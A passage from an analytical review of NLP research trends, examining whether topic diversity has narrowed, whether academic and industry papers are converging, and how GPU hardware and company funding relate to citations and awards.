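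Khanbayov and Kurban's data probably also include Findings or workshop papers. They describe the papers as main-conference papers, but they count 3,113 at ACL in 2023, while *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* counts 1,074. If the proportion of Findings or workshop papers changed over the years, the mix of topics might have changed as a result.

Over a longer period, the field seems to have replaced topics more than it has reduced their number. *The ACL OCL Corpus* (2023) reports that syntax, the study of sentence structure, fell from 20% of papers in 2000 to 2% in 2021, while computational social science, which uses text to study society, rose from 1% to 10%. On their own, these two changes would make the field more balanced, because a medium-sized topic replaced a very large one. Machine translation peaked at about 19% in the 2010s, and ethics hardly existed as a topic before 2016.

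A linguist might still feel that the field had narrowed, since the topic that nearly disappeared was the closest to linguistics. *We are Who We Cite* (2023) gives this impression some support. NLP papers cite a less varied set of fields than they used to and rely more on NLP and computer science, whereas papers in other fields have become more interdisciplinary. Between 2010 and 2020, the most cited NLP papers drew on fewer fields than the less cited ones, reversing the earlier pattern. Young researchers who model their work on the most cited papers may therefore learn to draw on fewer fields themselves.

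Studies of ACL's conferences also cover a shrinking part of the field. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) reports that active NLP researchers published about 80% of their papers at these conferences until 2020, but 63% in 2025. The share at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4% to 31%. The ACL data make NLP look more varied than it is if the papers that moved are mostly about training language models, and less varied if researchers moved because they wanted to try something unusual.

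*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares several sciences by measuring how much vocabulary the papers in each one share. Computer science papers were growing more alike well before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and the trend has slowed slightly since 2021. ChatGPT therefore did not start the trend and does not seem to have accelerated it. The similarity among papers in physics and in mathematics has barely changed.

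The same study shows that a measure based on vocabulary can easily mislead. In the health and life sciences, papers seemed to grow much more alike after 2022. Much of the similarity came from stock phrases that authors use to present a paper, and the increase was far smaller after the researchers removed 105 of these phrases.

### Are academic and industry papers becoming more alike?

Companies could also narrow the range of research if academics gave up distinctive interests to work on the same things as industry. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) looked for this convergence in the set of conference papers that the same team also used to compare the novelty of academic and industry work. For each year from 2000 to 2022, the team counted how often each sector's papers named particular methods, tools, datasets and metrics.

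They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists contain the same items in the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose academics mention BERT three times and an older kind of neural network four times, while companies do the reverse. The similarity is

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (√(3² + 4²) × √(4² + 3²)) = 24 / 25 = 0.96.

The similarity between the two sectors rose slowly for years, then sharply from 2018, when Google released BERT. After that, papers published three years apart had much less in common than before, so both sectors were changing their methods faster and in similar ways.

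Some of the slow rise could be a statistical effect. Industry alone produced only about 1,400 of the papers over the whole period, so its early lists were short and would have differed from the academic ones partly by chance. The jump after 2018 is harder to explain this way. But two sectors can become more alike while both become more varied, if each takes up the other's topics and keeps its own.

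Similarity between academic and industry papers cannot establish which sector followed the other. Zhao and colleagues searched for the earlier industry papers most similar to academic papers from 2009 and 2014. The industry papers they found were mainly about machine translation, which they interpret as a sign that industrial demand drove academic research. To support that interpretation, they would need to show that industry papers resemble earlier academic papers less closely than academic papers resemble earlier industry ones. Otherwise, both sectors may have had a long-standing interest in translation.

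*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examines whether academics were adopting industry's habits as well as its topics. It uses a sample of about 9,250 AI papers with published code, a third of them in NLP. Purely academic teams wrote almost 80% of the sample, so they would have covered more topics than companies simply because they wrote more papers. To correct for this, Houssard drew random samples of equal size from each group a thousand times and averaged the results. Academic papers still had higher Shannon entropy, a measure of topic diversity, in every field.

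Mixed teams resembled industry teams, and papers with at least one company author also combined topics in more conventional ways. This conflicts with Yamauchi and Katsurai's finding that joint papers did not differ significantly in content from others. The two studies used such different samples and measures that it is hard to say which is more reliable. Even if Houssard is right, the reason may be that companies join academics who already share their interests.

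The sectors remained distinct in other respects. Academic teams formally published 23% of their papers, compared with 5% for companies, while companies put more effort into making their code presentable and easy to use. Houssard concludes that purely academic research has kept its own norms and that the sectors converge mainly in mixed teams.

### Did the method win because it works?

Researchers may also converge on a method because it is better than the alternatives. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that this has happened repeatedly in AI. In his view, building researchers' knowledge of a problem into a program helps for a while, but general methods that can use ever more computing power do better in the long run. His examples include speech recognition in the 1970s, where statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words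 and the human vocal tract, and chess, where programs beat the world champion by searching enormous numbers of moves.

If Sutton is right, a fall in diversity may be a sign of progress, since fields abandon ideas that prove wrong, as astronomers did with the theory that the Sun goes round the Earth. Klinger and colleagues accept that some of the variety in AI research may come from inertia, or from academics who lack the skills or equipment to use the best methods. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rapid spread of the transformer and BERT to their superior performance, with help from open-source software. Researchers later abandoned BERT quickly even though Google, which developed it, was no less wealthy than before, and this fits Zhao and colleagues' explanation.

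Bender, Gebru and colleagues made the opposing case in a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, though they were not replying to Sutton. They argued that even if large models perform well, the attention they receive has an opportunity cost "as researchers pour effort away from directions requiring less resources", a passage that Klinger and colleagues quote. Approaches that need fewer resources then have fewer people working on them, so their weak results do not prove that they are inferior.

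The history of neural networks supports both sides. They eventually succeeded because they could exploit more computing power, as Sutton would expect. But backpropagation, the procedure that trains them, had little practical use for decades. If everyone had dropped it in favour of whatever worked best at the time, there might have been nothing to scale up. Older ideas can also be useful alongside newer ones. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with traditional tree search.

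Sutton's argument is strongest as a prediction about methods over several decades, as computing becomes much cheaper. It gives less guidance about what researchers should do in the meantime, when economic models suggest that too few of them will work on alternatives. It is also little help in judging which questions deserve an answer. A program that translates perfectly would not explain how children learn grammar, so better translation scores are no reason to stop studying how they do.

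Resources can influence research even when everyone judges methods purely by their results. If the methods that perform best are those that use the most computing power, the groups with the most computing power will be ahead.

### What would separate the two explanations

Both explanations predict that researchers will converge after a breakthrough, so a decline in topic diversity is not enough to tell which is right. They differ over who should switch to the new method. If merit drives the change, researchers should switch when the method does better on their own problem. Translation specialists might switch at once, while people whose problem it does not help might never switch. Among researchers with the same problem and equal access to the method, those with company funding or company co-authors should switch no sooner than the rest. If resources drive the change, these company ties should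 predict who switches, even where the method brings little improvement.

The topics that researchers abandon are also informative. Research on parsing, the automatic analysis of sentence structure, may have declined for good reason, since parsing worked well for English and systems such as translators no longer needed it as a separate step. But most of the world's languages have too little labelled data to build a good parser. If researchers also stopped working on parsing in those languages, success cannot be the reason, though they may have decided that parsing was no longer worth the trouble.

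Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and propose testing whether organisations change their topics after citing or working with companies, and whether researchers change theirs after moving to industry. The later studies of convergence do not run these tests. Khanbayov and Kurban make no claim about causes, and Houssard compares different teams instead of following the same people over time.

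Zhao and colleagues found that papers citing a more even mix of academic, industry and joint work were more similar to papers from the other sector. But the relationship was weak. The mix of references, the year, the type of institution and the numbers of authors, institutions and references together accounted for only 5% of the variation in similarity. The finding also doesn't show whether reading industry papers changed anyone's topic, since people who already work on a company's topics would cite its papers anyway.

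Researchers could also adapt Ahmed and Wahed's synthetic control to estimate how diverse research topics at universities would have been without deep learning, making separate estimates for universities with many company ties and similar universities with few. The comparison conferences would have to come from computer science, where papers were already growing more alike for other reasons.

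## Whether more resources bring more attention

Researchers in a field can study a wide range of topics and still give most of their attention to its richest members. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis could not compare papers' computing costs with their citation counts because papers rarely give enough detail to work out a cost. Other researchers have instead used the hardware or funding that papers mention.

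### The hardware behind NLP papers

Chen and colleagues examined 13,921 papers from the main programmes of ACL, EMNLP and NAACL between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to search the full texts for the type and number of GPUs used. On 400 papers that people had also read, the model scored 0.88 out of 1 for identifying both correctly.

They define a paper's GPU capability as the number of GPUs multiplied by their theoretical peak speed. An A100 peaks at 312 TFLOP/s, so eight of them have a capability of 8 × 312 = 2,496 TFLOP/s. If a paper describes several set-ups, only the largest counts. The measure leaves out running time, so eight GPUs count the same whether they ran for an afternoon or three months.

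Only 5,360 of the papers (38.5%) gave both a recognisable GPU type and how many were used, though this share rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. Papers with company authors were about as likely as others to give these details, so differences in reporting probably don't explain the differences between institutions.

Median computing capability rose from about 91 TFLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, equivalent to four A100s. Most of the growth came from newer chips and medium-sized set-ups. Even in 2025, only 11.7% of papers that reported how many GPUs they used had nine or more.

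Equipment was most powerful in research on code, language modelling and agents (language models that carry out tasks by using other software), and generally weaker in research on syntax, sentiment and the structure of conversations. Papers with a company author used equipment with 85% more capability than other papers from the same year, conference and topic. Papers written jointly by companies and universities had 57% more than the rest, but this advantage seems to come mainly from the company's involvement. Of papers with an author at a Chinese institution, 30.4% were in the best-equipped fifth for their year, the highest share of any country. Israel, Spain and Switzerland were each below 20%.

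### How much attention goes with better equipment

Well-equipped papers seem to get some extra attention, but not in proportion to their equipment. From 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth of each year's papers had 83.9% to 89.9% of all reported capability, but only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. A fifth of papers chosen at random would receive about 20% of the citations and awards. A few papers receive a great many citations, but most of those papers are outside the best-equipped fifth.

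The best-equipped papers were 1.6 times as likely as the others to reach the most-cited tenth for their year and conference (14.5% compared with 9.1%), but about 71% of the papers in that tenth came from outside the best-equipped group. When a paper named a type of GPU without giving a number, Chen and colleagues counted it as having used a single GPU. This must have put some well-equipped papers in the wrong group, which probably makes the link between resources and citations look weaker than it is.

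Better-equipped papers may also differ in topic or have larger teams. To adjust for this, Chen and colleagues took 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023 with full hardware details and ranked each by citations against papers on the same topic from the same year. They also adjusted for the conference, team size and number of organisations involved. A paper at the 60th percentile has more citations than about 60% of the papers in its comparison group. Ten times the capability was associated with a rise of 3.52 percentile points, or three to four places among 100 papers.

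Chen and colleagues also found that adding GPU capability to a statistical model that already included a paper's topic, year, conference and team size raised R² by 0.0042. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for, so capability explained an additional 0.42% of the variation in papers' ranks.

A difference can matter even if it adds little to R², because citations depend on so many things that no single one explains much. The size of the difference also depends on which outcome is measured.

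| Outcome | Difference with ten times the capability |
|---|---|
| Citation rank for the topic and year | 3.52 percentile points higher |
| Citation rank in the broader fields used by OpenAlex, a research database | 1.26 percentile points higher, which could be chance |
| Number of citations | 61.2% higher |
| Probability of being in the most-cited tenth | 3.84 percentage points higher |
| Probability of winning an award | 0.86 percentage points higher, which could be chance |

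The first and third rows differ greatly because ranks compress the top of the scale. If the most cited paper on a topic has 3,000 citations and the second has 300, they are one place apart. Citation counts, by contrast, depend heavily on such highly cited papers. For anyone worried about which papers the whole field reads, the 61.2% is arguably the more relevant figure.

Chen and colleagues also analyzed the number of GPUs separately from their age. Having more GPUs was associated with more citations on most measures, while having newer chips was associated with them less consistently. Ten times as many GPUs went with 1.7 times the odds of winning an award, but only 111 papers in this analysis had won one. Newer chips had no clear link with awards.

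Chen and colleagues tested whether reputation could explain the link, since famous researchers may also have the most GPUs. On the 2,077 papers with the necessary data, they adjusted for the authors' earlier citations and experience and the visibility of their institutions, which lowered the estimate only from 3.13 to 2.74 percentile points. They also repeated the main analysis on papers from Findings, the companion volume, and got a similar result of 4.6 points.

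However, adjusting for topic can hide part of the effect of equipment, which might bring attention by letting a group study an expensive topic. Suppose papers on syntax receive 10 citations on average and papers on agents receive 40, regardless of hardware. A comparison within each topic would find that equipment makes no difference, yet a group that can only afford to study syntax would receive 30 fewer citations per paper. The comparison of highly cited papers did not adjust for topic, and the best-equipped papers were still only 1.6 times as likely to be among them. Equipment is therefore unlikely to bring an enormous advantage through the choice of topic, at least among papers at these conferences.

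### Research on large general-purpose models

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* covers 5,889 accepted papers on large general-purpose models from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. Institutions whose papers used more GPUs had only slightly more citations per paper. Citations were more strongly linked to processing speed, but some institutions with modest equipment produced highly cited papers. The typical paper used four GPUs and had eight citations. The averages were 46 GPUs and 40 citations, because a few papers had far more of each.

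The study also looked at about 600 papers rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, a machine learning conference. The computing power behind these papers was somewhat lower on average than for accepted papers, but the two distributions were very similar. The study still concludes that more GPU power makes publication at a leading conference more likely. The evidence is weak because it comes from one conference and the rejected papers may have had other weaknesses.

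The median number of GPUs for the conference papers in Chen and colleagues' data is also four. In both studies, papers with more computing power tend to get somewhat more attention, but many papers do well without much of it, and many that use a lot of it attract little notice.

The studies differ on whether the number of GPUs or their speed matters more. One reason may be that *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* compares averages for institutions without adjusting for topic or year. An institution with the fastest chips probably has other advantages too, such as well-known staff. The paper's hardware data are also less reliable. The language model it used found the number of GPUs in 116 of 312 papers, while two researchers who read the same papers found it in 172. Chen and colleagues' comparison of individual papers is better evidence about what hardware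 itself might contribute.

Even a perfect reading of the papers would miss some of the equipment, because papers don't always report all of it. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* also surveyed 229 first authors and compared the stated and actual number of GPUs for 140 papers. In 46% of cases the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 15% they had used fewer. They had used some of the extra GPUs for experiments that they left out of the paper. Errors like these usually make a link look weaker than it is, so the true link between hardware and citations may be somewhat stronger than either study found.

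Neither measure includes the computing power that researchers use through a company's service. A paper that relies entirely on GPT-4 may report no GPUs, even though the model ran in a large data centre. Chen and colleagues think this omission affects their figures for recent years more than their citation results, which stop in 2023.

### Papers with company funding

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* groups 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 by the funding they acknowledged. It reports that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or charitable funding and 2% of papers that acknowledged no funding.

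| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Average citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or charitable | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

These percentages exaggerate the companies' lead. Each is a group's h-index divided by its number of papers. Company-funded papers have an h-index of 570, which means that 570 of them have at least 570 citations each. Publicly funded papers have an h-index of 893, so a publicly funded paper needed 893 citations to count as highly cited, while a company-funded one needed 570.

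The calculation also favours small groups. Ten papers with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 citations have an h-index of 5, so half of them count as highly cited. Adding another ten papers with the same citation counts raises the h-index only to 7, so the share that counts as highly cited falls to 35%.

The medians are a fairer comparison. The median company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median publicly funded one and more than eight times as many as the median paper with no acknowledged funding. But the study does not adjust these figures for topic, year, team size or institution. It also reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations and states that funding therefore accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%.

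Klinger and colleagues did make such adjustments in their study of AI papers up to 2020, and found that papers with company authors still had about 2.1 times as many citations as others. If company papers have 85% more hardware capability, and ten times the capability goes with 61.2% more citations, hardware would account for about 14% more citations (1.612 to the power of log₁₀ 1.85 is roughly 1.14). This estimate is rough, because the figures come from different sets of papers and reported hardware is an imperfect measure of computing power, but it suggests that companies attract attention mostly in ways other than through better hardware.

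Companies gain attention partly by hiring people who already have a following and by releasing tools that others cite. A great many researchers who use PyTorch, for example, cite Meta's paper on it. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis believe that researchers also praise work because it comes from a prestigious place. The funding data are consistent with that, but they cannot separate the effect of prestige from that of useful software or better research.

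### How insular company-funded research is

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* describes company-funded research as increasingly insular and biased towards recent work, but both differences are small. Company-funded papers devoted two percentage points more of their citations to other company-funded papers than the average across the three groups. The other two groups favoured their own papers even more, so company-funded research was the least insular of the three by this measure.

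Company-funded papers cited works that were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for publicly funded papers and 5.08 for those without funding. The gap between company and public funding is about seven weeks. Company-funded papers probably also concentrate on fast-moving topics with less old work to cite. The small gap is not evidence that companies cause researchers to neglect older work, though a researcher who reads nothing from before 2015 may well miss good ideas.

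The company-funded share of papers fell after 2020, but this did not mean that companies' work got less attention. By 2021, other AI papers were citing company-funded work more often than its volume would predict. The study suggests that companies are turning away from conferences because they can get attention without them. Meta, for example, put its report on the first Llama model online, and OpenAI introduced ChatGPT on its own website. Companies were also cutting costs, and the pandemic had made it more common to post papers without waiting for peer review. The share could have fallen simply because other research grew faster, even if companies funded as many papers as before.

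### Where ideas come from

A paper's citation count does not show whether anyone used its ideas. Scholars also disagree about where new ideas originate, according to Zhao and colleagues. Some think that universities produce the more novel ideas and companies adopt and refine them, while others think company researchers are more likely to drive new AI technologies.

*Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues, 2023) followed phrases through the citations of 166,455 AI papers published up to 2020. It calls a phrase a meme if it tends to pass from a paper to those that cite it. For example, if 200 papers cite at least one paper whose abstract mentions "random forest", and 50 of them use the phrase in their own abstracts, its "sticking factor" is 50 / 200 = 0.25. If 10 of the 1,000 papers that cite no such work also use the phrase, the probability that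 it appears without being copied is 0.01, so it is 25 times as likely to appear in papers that cite such work as in those that don't. Multiplying 25 by the share of all papers that use the phrase (60 / 1,200 = 0.05) gives a meme score of 1.25.

Giziński and colleagues then calculated separate sticking factors for papers from universities, from 17 large technology companies and from both together. Across all phrases, ideas from the companies spread no more readily on average than ideas from universities. But the same phrase spread more often from company papers than from university papers. For example, if a university paper and a Google paper both discussed random forests, people who cited the Google paper would be more likely to use the phrase themselves.

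This fits the view that large companies amplify ideas more than they originate them, but the method does not identify who had an idea first. If a university invented something and Google later wrote about it, the method would count the phrase's spread from Google's paper as Google's success. The phrases are also a rough stand-in for ideas. Of the 251 most contagious phrases, fifty fell into a leftover category that included words like "paper" and "results", and only seven were about NLP.

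The companies' advantage could also be partly a statistical effect. Only about 0.5% of the papers came purely from large technology companies. If just two papers cite a company paper that contains a phrase, the sticking factor can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Giziński and colleagues left out the zeros when they compared the averages. If they did the same when comparing identical phrases, phrases from the companies, the smallest group, would seem to spread more than they do.

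Papers written jointly by universities and large technology companies did best on citations. About 54% had none from other papers in the collection, compared with 61% of company papers and 65% of academic ones. Giziński and colleagues conclude that the usual account of Big Tech dominating AI research is too simple. Their data end before ChatGPT's release, though, and leave out organisations such as Anthropic that often publish outside the venues that research databases cover.

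In NLP, ideas seem to have travelled both ways between academia and industry. In a study of how similar academic and industry papers are, Zhao and colleagues recount how IBM helped start the statistical approach to machine translation in the early 1990s. Academics' methods based on recurrent neural networks began to replace it around 2014, and Google's transformer followed in 2017. Zhao and colleagues also find that academia's dominance in the field's network of methods, tools and datasets weakens when the main technology changes. If so, the years since 2018 may be a poor guide to how ideas flow when the technology is more stable.

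The same study found that companies made up 20% of the author affiliations on the papers it examined and 18% on the works those papers cited. Company research is therefore not overrepresented in ordinary reference lists, although the cited works are older and come partly from years when companies published less. By contrast, Aitken and colleagues found that industry produced more than half of the recent models, datasets and record scores that papers relied on. Companies seem to influence what researchers use much more than what they read.

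*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* says that the foundations of generative AI came from universities, but that companies now dominate the most advanced work. The history of machine translation only partly fits this account, because companies made basic contributions early on. But a group that cannot train large models today will find it harder to respond to Google's next idea than academics did in 2014.

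### Attention from work outside the conferences

Chen and colleagues found the weak link between hardware and citations within a fairly narrow range of hardware. In their data, 95% of papers used hardware capable of no more than 6,048 TFLOP/s, equivalent to about 19 A100s. Harvard's Kempner Institute alone has roughly 1,100 GPUs. The study therefore mostly compares groups that used a few GPUs with groups that used a dozen or two, and provides little evidence about what a company gains from using thousands.

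The study leaves out the companies' own reports on GPT-4 and Llama because they did not appear at the three conferences. Including them would probably strengthen the link between hardware and attention, since these models are among the most expensive in the field and thousands of NLP papers have used them.

Reviewers may also hide part of the advantage. If they accept papers that have either an excellent idea or an impressive large experiment, groups with few GPUs need better ideas to get in. Accepted papers from poor and rich groups might then receive equal numbers of citations even though GPUs had helped the rich groups. The similarity between accepted and rejected papers at ICLR suggests that this effect is small there, but that comparison includes only research that was finished and submitted.

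### Influence without citations

Citations don't measure some kinds of power, such as the power DARPA used when it began to insist on yearly measurements. A small subfield could have few citations of any kind and still depend on one funder or one company's model for its choice of questions.

A weak link between GPUs and citations counts against the first step of Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis's argument, that the most admired results require expensive experiments. At the main NLP conferences, most highly cited papers come from outside the best-equipped fifth, and a paper that used four GPUs can win an award, so researchers competing for attention there need not assume that the group with the most hardware will win.

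Resources could still determine what people study without affecting who gets cited. Suppose ten groups want to find out how the choice of training text affects large models, but only two can afford to. The other eight write good papers on cheaper questions, and all ten groups are cited equally often. A study of citations would find no advantage for the rich groups, although eight of the ten had given up the question they wanted to answer. Powerful hardware is concentrated in research on agents, code and language modelling, as we would expect if resources were limiting what people study. But we would see the same pattern if the people studying syntax had never wanted more GPUs.
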